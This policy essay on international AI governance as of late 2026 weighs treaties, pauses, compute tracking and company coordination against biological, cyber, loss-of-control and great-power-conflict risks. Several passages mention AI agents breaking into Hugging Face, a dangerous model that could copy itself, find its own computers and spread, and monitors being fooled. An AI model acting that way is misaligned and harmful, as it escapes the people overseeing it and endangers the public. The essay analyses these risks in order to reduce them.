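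The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this rate such an error shifts the dates by only about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that some doublings are harder than others, since going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

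It is less clear what the measure means for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's results with data from inside two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of doubling, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. Models are also weaker at judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If these objections are right, diplomats could have another year or two before AI can do long research projects alone. The objections offer less reassurance about hacking, where models improve fastest because a program can often check whether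 an attack worked.

### The argument of "The Closing Window"

In an August 2026 paper, Barnett asks whether governments that later decide to restrain AI would still be able to. Barnett starts from the modest claim that the option is worth keeping even for governments that don't want to use it now, then works out what governments would need to restrain AI and how they could lose the option.

| What governments need | What could take it away | Could they get it back? |
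|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of where AI chips are | Smuggling, stockpiling, wide sales, or chip factories in many more countries | With difficulty |
| Monitoring that rivals trust | New ways to fool it | Yes |
| A compute threshold that still catches dangerous models | Better algorithms or a new kind of AI | Almost impossible |
| | Training spread over many small clusters, or research that escapes restrictions | With difficulty |
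| A world without a catastrophically dangerous model | Somebody trains one, and it may then leak or spread by itself | Almost impossible |
| Political support | Refusal of inspections, company lobbying, or unwillingness to enforce | Yes |
| | Dependence on AI, war, or a larger number of AI powers | With difficulty |

Barnett gives no dates, but the links between the 15 pathways imply a rough order. Refusing inspections does its damage early, because chips then spread without records and rivals can't check each other's research. The refusal is also one of the easiest setbacks to reverse. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep mistrust. Meanwhile, algorithms improve, so smaller clusters become dangerous. Eight of the other 14 pathways lead directly to someone training a catastrophically dangerous model. After that, governments would have to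 control who runs AI as well as who trains it. If such a model could copy itself and find its own computers, even shutting down the internet might not stop it.

Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so Barnett recommends that governments act early to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring, watch what AI can do and talk to their rivals.

The argument depends heavily on what counts as "catastrophically dangerous". Barnett includes models that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, but assumes that existing models don't qualify, so people could keep using them during a halt. That assumption is doubtful. Newsroom America reports that a METR study found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that the company redacted most of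 the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If today's models already qualify, a halt would have to restrict their use too, which would demand a greater sacrifice. Even if they don't qualify, outsiders can't tell how close they are to doing so.

Barnett also expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies will be worried enough to enforce the rules abroad. But a pause mainly costs money, while an attack on a nuclear power's data centre could start a war, so a government could well accept a pause and still refuse to launch an attack.

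Uncertainty about the point of no return justifies precautions that require small sacrifices better than those that require large ones, and one of the recommendations would require a large sacrifice from some countries. Barnett recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and offering those buyers access to chips over the internet instead. Governments that asked in Bridgetown for regional pools of chips would then give up the independence they wanted.

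The case for tracking new chips survives all of these objections, because hidden chips wear out and better algorithms never do.

### How long a pause by the leaders would hold

If only the leading companies stopped, the others would catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a similar estimate by Mozilla.

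Moonshot could need more or less time to catch up than its three-month lag suggests. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and the lag grew to 93 days only because no better open-weight model appeared in the next 29. Kimi scored 337 and the best closed model 368, a gap of 31 points. The leaders took 84 days to gain 14 points over the summer, then 69 days to gain the next 31. Moonshot would need a little over two months to close the gap at the faster rate and about six at the slower one. Such comparisons are also rough because, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, every benchmark belongs to a particular era.

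The interval also depends on how fast each side moves. If the gap is worth g months of progress at full speed, and followers and leaders move at fractions f and l of that speed, the followers draw level after

g / (f − l) months

| Leaders' speed | Followers' speed | Time to close a three-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 3 months |
| Stopped | Half | 6 months |
| Half | Full | 6 months |
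| Half | Three quarters | 12 months |
| Half | Half | The gap stays |

If the leaders slow down, their followers probably will too, because followers learn from the leaders' published ideas and train on their models' answers. Limiting followers' access to chips would also slow them, but this matters more over several years than over three months.

A halt to new releases would not pause development, whether it applied to the leaders or to open-weight developers. If the leaders kept their new models to themselves, followers would have less to copy, but the leaders would still build and use those models internally, where loss of control can begin. If open-weight developers stopped publishing, attackers would be limited to Kimi and its predecessors, though they could still modify them.

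Companies' unreleased models may be well ahead of their public ones, in which case the true gap is longer. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. The three-month figure is therefore a guide only to a pause by the United States alone, since a joint pause would bind Moonshot too. Three to six months is enough to repair a lot of software. Governments needed about that long for the nuclear notification convention, but every treaty with inspectors has taken much longer.

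### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House in March 2026, think strong agreement may become possible only after an AI crisis. The United States and China put national advantage first, other countries want access, and companies have far more money and expertise than regulators. A crisis can change this for a while, because leaders must act quickly and opponents find it harder to block them.

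Not every crisis does. They compare three:

- The financial crisis of 2007–08 hurt all the major economies at once, and they had central banks and finance ministries ready to respond. It led to new international rules on bank capital.
- The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reformed its own cyber defences, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act.
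- Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, yet produced little lasting machinery. Governments disputed its origin and blamed each other, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

On this evidence, an AI failure that froze banks in New York and Shanghai on the same day would be more likely to produce an agreement than an engineered outbreak of unknown origin. A war between the United States and China would make agreement least likely, because it would end the talks.

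Three cases are too few to prove that agreement requires a crisis. The superpowers signed the test ban ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, which suggests that a near miss can be enough. There have already been some smaller warnings about AI. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, governments and companies have produced a joint call and a voluntary accord and promised an incident channel, but they have set no binding limit.

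Because the opportunity for agreement after a crisis is short, Wilkinson and colleagues advise governments to draft treaty texts now. States would settle the scope, main duties and language in advance and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement, until later. The texts would be modular, so that they could be adapted to different crises, and would include agreed red lines that trigger specific responses. Testing institutes would get formal emergency roles.

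Their example of a prepared text is the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which limits a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The first proposals date from 2009, but countries did not agree on the amendment until 2016, so having drafts did not prevent seven years of bargaining. The notification convention is a better precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on warning neighbours the year before Chernobyl. Leaving enforcement until later is riskier for AI, because enforcement is the issue the United States and China are least likely to settle quickly.

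A deeper objection to waiting for a crisis is that people may not recover from the first real one. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems of controlling AI to appear only in systems so capable that a failure would be unrecoverable. Suppose that 20% of first crises are unrecoverable and that half of the others lead to a strong agreement. Waiting would then produce a strong agreement 40% of the time. Preparing texts in advance can raise the share of recoverable crises that lead to agreement, but only safer development can make an unrecoverable crisis less likely. Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach second-best. It suits cyberattacks, which vary widely in size, much better than loss of control, where small incidents may not resemble a large one.

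### One treaty or several stages

A comprehensive treaty would introduce limits, inspections and penalties together. Countries could then trade concessions on different issues, such as accepting inspections in return for chips, and there would be no period in which only the cautious ones restrained themselves. The main drawback is that such a treaty would take a long time, and better algorithms could make its compute limits out of date before it took effect. Scher and colleagues, who drafted such a treaty, also describe a staged version that builds up to the full agreement.

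The Montreal Protocol is an example of a treaty that worked in stages. In 1987 its members agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 wealthy members brought their deadline forward to 1996. A two-thirds majority could tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty without another round of ratification.

A first agreement can remove the pressure for a second, as happened with nuclear testing. The 1963 ban ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public but let the nuclear powers keep testing underground. A full ban did not open for signature until 1996 and is still not in force. An AI declaration that reassured voters but changed nothing could have the same effect, whereas a registry of AI chips would make later limits easier to check.

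An agreement is harder to sustain than to start. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to continue for decades, and 20 years would include five American presidential elections. Over that time, the forgone benefits would look larger, and any progress in algorithms would make cheating easier. Letting people keep using safe models would make the halt easier to sustain.

Agreeing limits in stages saves little time if each stage needs its own treaty. Three two-year rounds would take as long as the Montreal Protocol. Governments could instead ratify one treaty in which agreed measurements automatically trigger later limits. The 2015 Iran deal had a similar mechanism. UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise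 the result. An automatic limit on AI would face the same problem if a country disputed the measurement that required it to stop.

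## Judging the arrangements risk by risk

An agreement that arrived in time would still have to pass the other four tests. As of December 2026, the arrangements in force do not fully pass any test for any of the four risks. The table covers everything governments and companies already apply, from the EU's AI Act to the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. A test is "partly met" if the arrangements address a real part of the problem and "unmet" if they address little or none of it.

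| Risk | Participation | Coverage | Detection | Response | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical attack | Partly met: treaties ban the weapons, but the US and China share no rule on models | Partly met: some laws require testing, but no shared rule limits the release of weights | Unmet: nobody can watch what people do with a downloaded model | Partly met: a developer can cut off a customer but cannot recall weights | Unmet: new open-weight models appear every few months and stay available |
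| Cyberattack on vital systems | Partly met: the US and China have promised to report incidents, not to limit hacking tools | Partly met: some developers test for hacking ability, but no AI agreement restrains states' own hackers | Partly met: victims often notice an attack but may not learn who launched it | Partly met: companies can repair flaws, but many users install repairs late | Unmet: attackers already use AI |
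| Loss of control | Unmet: neither the US nor China has accepted a limit on what companies build | Unmet: no rule forbids building a system that nobody can control | Partly met: outside evaluators work inside at least one company, but not for other governments | Partly met: a government can stop its own companies but has not promised to | Unmet: monitoring is getting harder, and no binding limit is close |
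| Conflict between major powers | Partly met: the US and China affirmed human control of nuclear weapons in 2024 | Partly met: that statement leaves out other weapons and the race itself | Unmet: neither side can check whether a human made a decision | Partly met: the two have promised an incident channel but published no rules for it | Partly met: the nuclear statement already exists, but either leader can drop it |

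International arrangements are weakest on loss of control because states have not agreed to any limits. Companies have done slightly more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the evaluators had begun work by November. They are supposed to examine training as well as finished models, so they could notice problems before a release. But no government requires this access, and officials in Beijing have little reason to rely on it.

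### The strongest proposal

The most demanding proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI. The first four columns of the next table describe the case where the United States and China have both ratified it. The last column covers whether they could ratify it soon enough and maintain it.

| Risk | Participation | Coverage | Detection | Response | Timing |
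|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical attack | Partly met: other states with capable developers would have to join too | Partly met: it would stop stronger models but leave today's open-weight models in use | Partly met: inspectors could find large training runs, but not misuse of a downloaded model | Partly met: members could seize chips, but not every copy of a model | Unmet: people would keep the models they had already downloaded |
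| Cyberattack on vital systems | Partly met: it would bind the leading AI powers, but attackers can work from any country | Partly met: models would stop getting better at hacking, but attacks with existing ones could continue | Partly met: inspectors could find new training, but not the author of an attack | Partly met: defenders would gain time but would still have to make the repairs | Unmet: attackers already use AI, and treaties with inspectors take years |
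| Loss of control | Partly met: the two powers have most of the computing power but would need others to follow | Met: it would ban large training runs and research that makes general AI more capable | Partly met: large sites are easy to find, but small clusters and experiments are not | Partly met: members could use force, but a hidden run could finish in days | Unmet: neither government wants such a treaty yet |
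| Conflict between major powers | Met: it would bind the two powers that matter most | Partly met: it would slow the race for stronger AI, but not the use of AI in weapons | Partly met: inspectors could count chips but would see least at military sites | Unmet: an attack to enforce the treaty could start a war | Unmet: a halt might have to last for decades of rivalry |

The draft treaty does best on loss of control, the danger it is mainly meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues also expect a halt to reduce misuse and instability between states. It probably would, because models would stop getting better at biology and hacking, but people would still have the existing models.

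### Marks that experts would dispute

The most contested judgment is how well the arrangements cover loss of control. Amodei wants to slow development without halting it. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei thinks gaining even a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn a lot from today's models about what goes wrong. Scher and colleagues want to prepare for a decades-long halt, since nobody knows how hard the problem is.

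The disagreement is ultimately about whether evaluators can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. They currently can't certify that a model is safe, so Amodei's approach would only partly meet the coverage test. It could fully meet the test if researchers found a reliable way to certify safety.

The draft treaty's mark should fall to "partly met" if existing models prove able to build better AI without skilled people, because the halt would let people keep using those models.

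The response mark for loss of control depends on the draft treaty's choice to let countries keep their AI chips. A country that abandoned the treaty could therefore start a dangerous training run quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would give other countries plenty of time to act, but it would also end most of today's uses of AI. They chose to let countries keep the chips to balance effectiveness against political support.

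People disagree about whether a rule on future AI models would come in time to help prevent a biological attack, because they disagree about how much today's models help attackers. The rule would still come in time if today's models add little to what an attacker could already do. If these models already give a small group most of what it needs, only defences can help. There is not yet enough evidence to tell which is true.

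Supporters of deterrence would also rate the treaty higher on its response to conflict, because they expect the threat of force to prevent the violation that would lead to an attack. This is plausible when both sides agree on the evidence, but the threat would matter most when they disagree about it.

### The smallest additions that would help

For conflict, the most useful small step is to define what triggers an alert between Washington and Beijing. GCSP's article offers a starting list of incidents, including stolen model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failed biological safeguards and a significant loss of control. Its 72-hour reporting window is reasonable for a company's report to a regulator but far too slow to prevent a war. The two governments could instead send an immediate alert whenever an AI agent might have entered the other country's military or vital systems,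 and a fuller report within 72 hours. This would improve the response to accidents, but it would not restrain a government that wanted to attack.

Governments could share early warnings and fixes to defend against cyberattacks. Tanner and colleagues describe how the American order of June 2026 directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of vital systems can coordinate finding and fixing flaws. The smallest addition would be to open the clearinghouse to operators in other countries and use the 30 days of early access to models for this work.

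The benefit of early access depends on how quickly people install repairs. Suppose that attackers can download an equally capable model 93 days after its release, the lag of the best open-weight model in early December. If half the remaining machines are repaired every 30 days, 12% are still exposed when attackers get the model. A 30-day head start cuts that to 6%. If repairing half the remaining machines takes 90 days, 49% are still exposed without the head start and 39% with it. Faster installation helps more than earlier access, though a hospital that cannot afford new equipment may need money as well as a warning.

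To reduce the risk of biological attack, countries that host capable developers could agree to test models in the same way before anyone releases the weights, and to keep the weights private if a model fails. Testing would change little without the second promise. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggests a test that would randomly assign non-experts to work with or without AI and compare how many in each group succeed. The result would persuade policymakers more than a model's score on a biology exam.

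Such a trial could use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, but it would need many people to detect a small effect. If 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% with it, a trial needs about 60 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. If AI raises the success rate only to 15%, it needs nearly 700 in each group. Developers release models too quickly to run the larger trial on every one, so governments would have to decide in advance what happens when the result is unclear. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals appear in the same review, would make developers provide positive evidence of safety, so developers would have to keep the weights private if the result were unclear.

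This addition would improve coverage and participation for future models. It could keep the danger from growing but not end it, because existing copies would remain.

Changing the result for loss of control would require large additions to the arrangements. At a minimum, the United States and China would have to monitor large training sites in both countries and stop training runs above an agreed limit until developers could show that the resulting systems would stay under control. They would first need a registry of AI chips, because visits to known sites would not reveal a hidden cluster in time. These steps would move participation and coverage from "unmet" to "partly met". To match the draft treaty's rating for coverage, governments would also have to restrict research, which is much harder to check.

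### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues argue for a halt because a superintelligence that nobody can control would threaten everyone, wherever it was built. They say developers do not know how to control one and cannot predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. They conclude that governments should stop development everywhere, well before it could produce such a system, and they argue that the United States and China have enough power to lead the effort.

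Scher and colleagues cite many experts who put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and argue that no government would accept such odds from a nuclear plant. That is a good reason to consider drastic measures. But a halt would not reduce the chance to zero, so the 10% should be compared with the danger that would remain under a halt, including secret projects and wars over enforcement. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to choose between the danger of a secret project and the danger of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

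They also consider whether a short pause would be enough, because AI might soon do the safety research itself. They reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. This seems a good reason to prepare for a long halt, but it doesn't show that one will be necessary. A treaty could let members end the halt once developers had years of success in solving such problems, which is one of the conditions suggested for the draft treaty.

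The case Scher and colleagues made in November 2025 that a halt is technically possible has since weakened. Algorithms have improved, and AI now does more of the research. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed for a given result to about a seventh. If algorithms ordinarily become three times as efficient each year, that equals nearly two years of improvement. Another such jump could make a carefully chosen training limit useless almost at once.

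A binding halt is therefore the only proposal so far that covers the whole danger from systems that nobody can control. It would probably stop large projects if both powers wanted it to. The weakest part of the case for a halt is whether they will want one in time.

### A narrower compact

Strategic Foresight Group proposes a compact on extreme risks that would leave the rest of AI policy to each country. It would set shared definitions and ways to report incidents and respond to crises, without a central regulator. According to ICT4Peace, the compact's minimum safeguards are meant to prevent AI from enabling weapons of mass destruction and people from irreversibly losing control of AI. GCSP's article adds cyberattack and mass manipulation. Neither source lists war between major powers as a separate risk.

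GCSP's article argues that states usually begin with narrow, practical measures, as they did with civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026) supports part of this, finding that the most feasible areas for cooperation in the near term are reporting incidents, agreeing on terms for different risks and helping countries build expertise, because none of these requires a government to reveal sensitive technical details or share computing power.

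Governments can agree to report incidents because reporting requires them to give up little, but for the same reason it will not stop a profitable but dangerous training run. A narrow reporting agreement is still worth having for cyberattacks and accidental conflict, where early warnings save time. For loss of control, it mainly helps build the habits and evidence that a later limit on training would need.

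Only a few states host AI developers, so Strategic Foresight Group wants importing countries to set conditions for any AI used in their markets. They could require a safety certificate or insurance, for example, or refuse to buy uncertified models for public services. Brazil and South Africa have large markets, and the United Arab Emirates has money and data centres, so together they could influence companies that none of them regulates directly.

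Like the EU's power to recall models, conditions set by buyers would do little about open weights or a model that a company uses only at home. Buyers would also need to agree on their conditions, or a developer could sell to whoever demanded the least.

*AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, sets out a proposal by Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, to combine flexible national pledges with testing and verification. Countries would strengthen their pledges over time, and political bodies would impose consequences on countries that ignored theirs. Pledges alone would be poorly suited to a weakest-link problem such as loss of control. Verification and consequences would help, but the United States and China find those parts hardest to accept.

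### What the leading country would lose

Many people in the United States object that binding restraint would end the country's lead without stopping China. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI development to shape its rules, and that their main task is to avoid wasting their advantage in computing power. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips, but that does not make the argument wrong.

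The objection holds against a pause by the United States alone. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public American one. The United States could not gain that much time by holding back unless China also slowed down or export controls widened the gap considerably. This is a good reason to seek Chinese agreement, and Amodei wants the United States to talk to China while keeping its export controls.

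The objection is weaker against a treaty that both countries can check, because such a treaty would bind the rival too. Scher and colleagues concede, however, that their version would give up the American lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A small advantage in one model does not automatically bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, engineers and allies. Bauschard also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make these other factors unimportant.

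How much a lead in AI helps depends on the risk. For cyberattack, a lead helps because defenders can use the best models to find flaws first. For loss of control, it helps only if the leader uses the time to make its systems safe. For conflict, a growing lead may provoke the rival to attack.

### A global authority and its dangers

Some proposals would create a powerful international authority. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, suggests a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor them, a joint laboratory and a way to settle disputes. Under this proposal, a core group of countries could start, but the rules should eventually apply to every country. Such an authority would address the weakest-link problem better than a voluntary compact.

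Critics fear that such a body could threaten liberty by tracking researchers, monitoring computers and deciding who may build AI. They also fear that it could entrench today's powers, since the countries that set it up could deny others a technology they already had.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse parts of their plan, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. A private company may build the first superintelligence with little public oversight, they say, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and joint control by several countries as safeguards.

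Their reply is convincing if the only alternative to their treaty is an unchecked race to superintelligence. It is less convincing as a defence of every power the treaty would create, because governments could set up an authority with fewer powers. Inspectors who only check that a data centre has stayed below a limit have much less power than an organisation that also sets the limit, runs the only laboratory allowed to exceed it and judges appeals. Separating those jobs would reduce the danger to liberty, though it would make the system somewhat slower. A joint laboratory needs particular caution, because whoever controlled it would gain the same unrivalled technology that makes private control frightening.

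Entrenchment is harder to avoid. The United States and China will not accept an effective limit unless they have a large say in it, and other countries have good reason to resent that. Giving other regions seats on the council and a share of the benefits would help, and so would inspecting the founding members' data centres first. A rule that expired unless members renewed it would give weaker states some influence but make the agreement less durable.

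### What countries can do without an agreement

Countries can do most on their own about cyberattack and least about conflict.

| Risk | Main measures without an agreement | Would they replace one? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on vital systems | Find and repair flaws, install repairs quickly, keep backups | Largely, except against attacks by major powers |
| Biological or chemical attack | Vaccines, outbreak monitoring, control of dangerous materials | No, but they matter most against models already in circulation |
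| Loss of control | National limits on developers, evaluators inside companies | No, unless reliable safety methods become cheap enough that every developer wants them |
| Conflict between major powers | Human control within each country's own forces | No, because each side still needs reassurance about the other |

National law can move faster than a treaty. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The November essay adds embedded evaluators and a "speed limit" on AI that builds better AI by itself. Because American companies make most of the leading models, one American law with these powers would cover more of the frontier than most treaties. It would also give other countries something concrete to ask of China.

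When several company heads called for more oversight, President Trump rejected the idea, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as Boak (2026) reports in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*. That guardrail would last only as long as the president's term. Even a good American law would not cover foreign developers, and American companies would press to relax it as their rivals caught up.

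National policy can also increase the risk of conflict. Tanner and colleagues report that Trump issued a memorandum in June ordering the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. A company that refused to let its model select targets, for instance, could lose its military business. He also asked for an update to the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, an update that could strengthen or weaken human control.

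A country can build defences without its rival's permission, but Scher and colleagues doubt that defences will be enough. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker because attacks are cheap and protection is very difficult. Software may eventually favour the defender, but they expect a dangerous period first, in which AI can attack systems that nobody has yet secured.

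That objection is strongest for contagious pathogens, because people die while scientists develop and test a vaccine. Defenders have better prospects against cyberattacks, since companies can write and distribute a software patch much faster. If people lose control of an AI system, secure networks could contain an early failure and give them a chance to shut the system down, but would do little to stop a system better at hacking than any defender.

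### When companies slow down together

A company can slow its AI development on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But a company that stops for long loses ground to its competitors. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools to slow development if it became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

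On 12 September Amodei published the essay calling for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, quickly expressed support. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that with so much money at stake, it is hard to imagine companies holding back unless they are sure their competitors will too.

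Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent all paying American subscribers. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement through their public statements, and that slower progress would make the subscriptions worth less. A court would have to decide whether publicly agreeing with a rival's essay amounts to an illegal agreement.

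According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to companies restraining themselves collectively. They accept that a company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But collective restraint is what would remove the competitive penalty for caution. If the courts agree with the plaintiffs, companies that want to slow down together will need the government's help.

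Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Both could be right about different activities, since sharing a method for detecting deceptive models seems much less likely to harm customers than agreeing on when each company may release its next product.

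A broad exemption from antitrust law could also let the leading companies design a slowdown that protects their position against newcomers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A government could instead approve a published safety limit, have independent evaluators check it, and keep the ban on agreements about prices and customers.

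With such approval, companies could gain time to repair software and test for biological dangers before releases. To reduce the risk of loss of control, their agreement could cover internal training sooner than a treaty could, but it would not bind Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Altman accepts that companies will need their government's help to coordinate internationally. Companies also cannot promise how a government will use AI in war.
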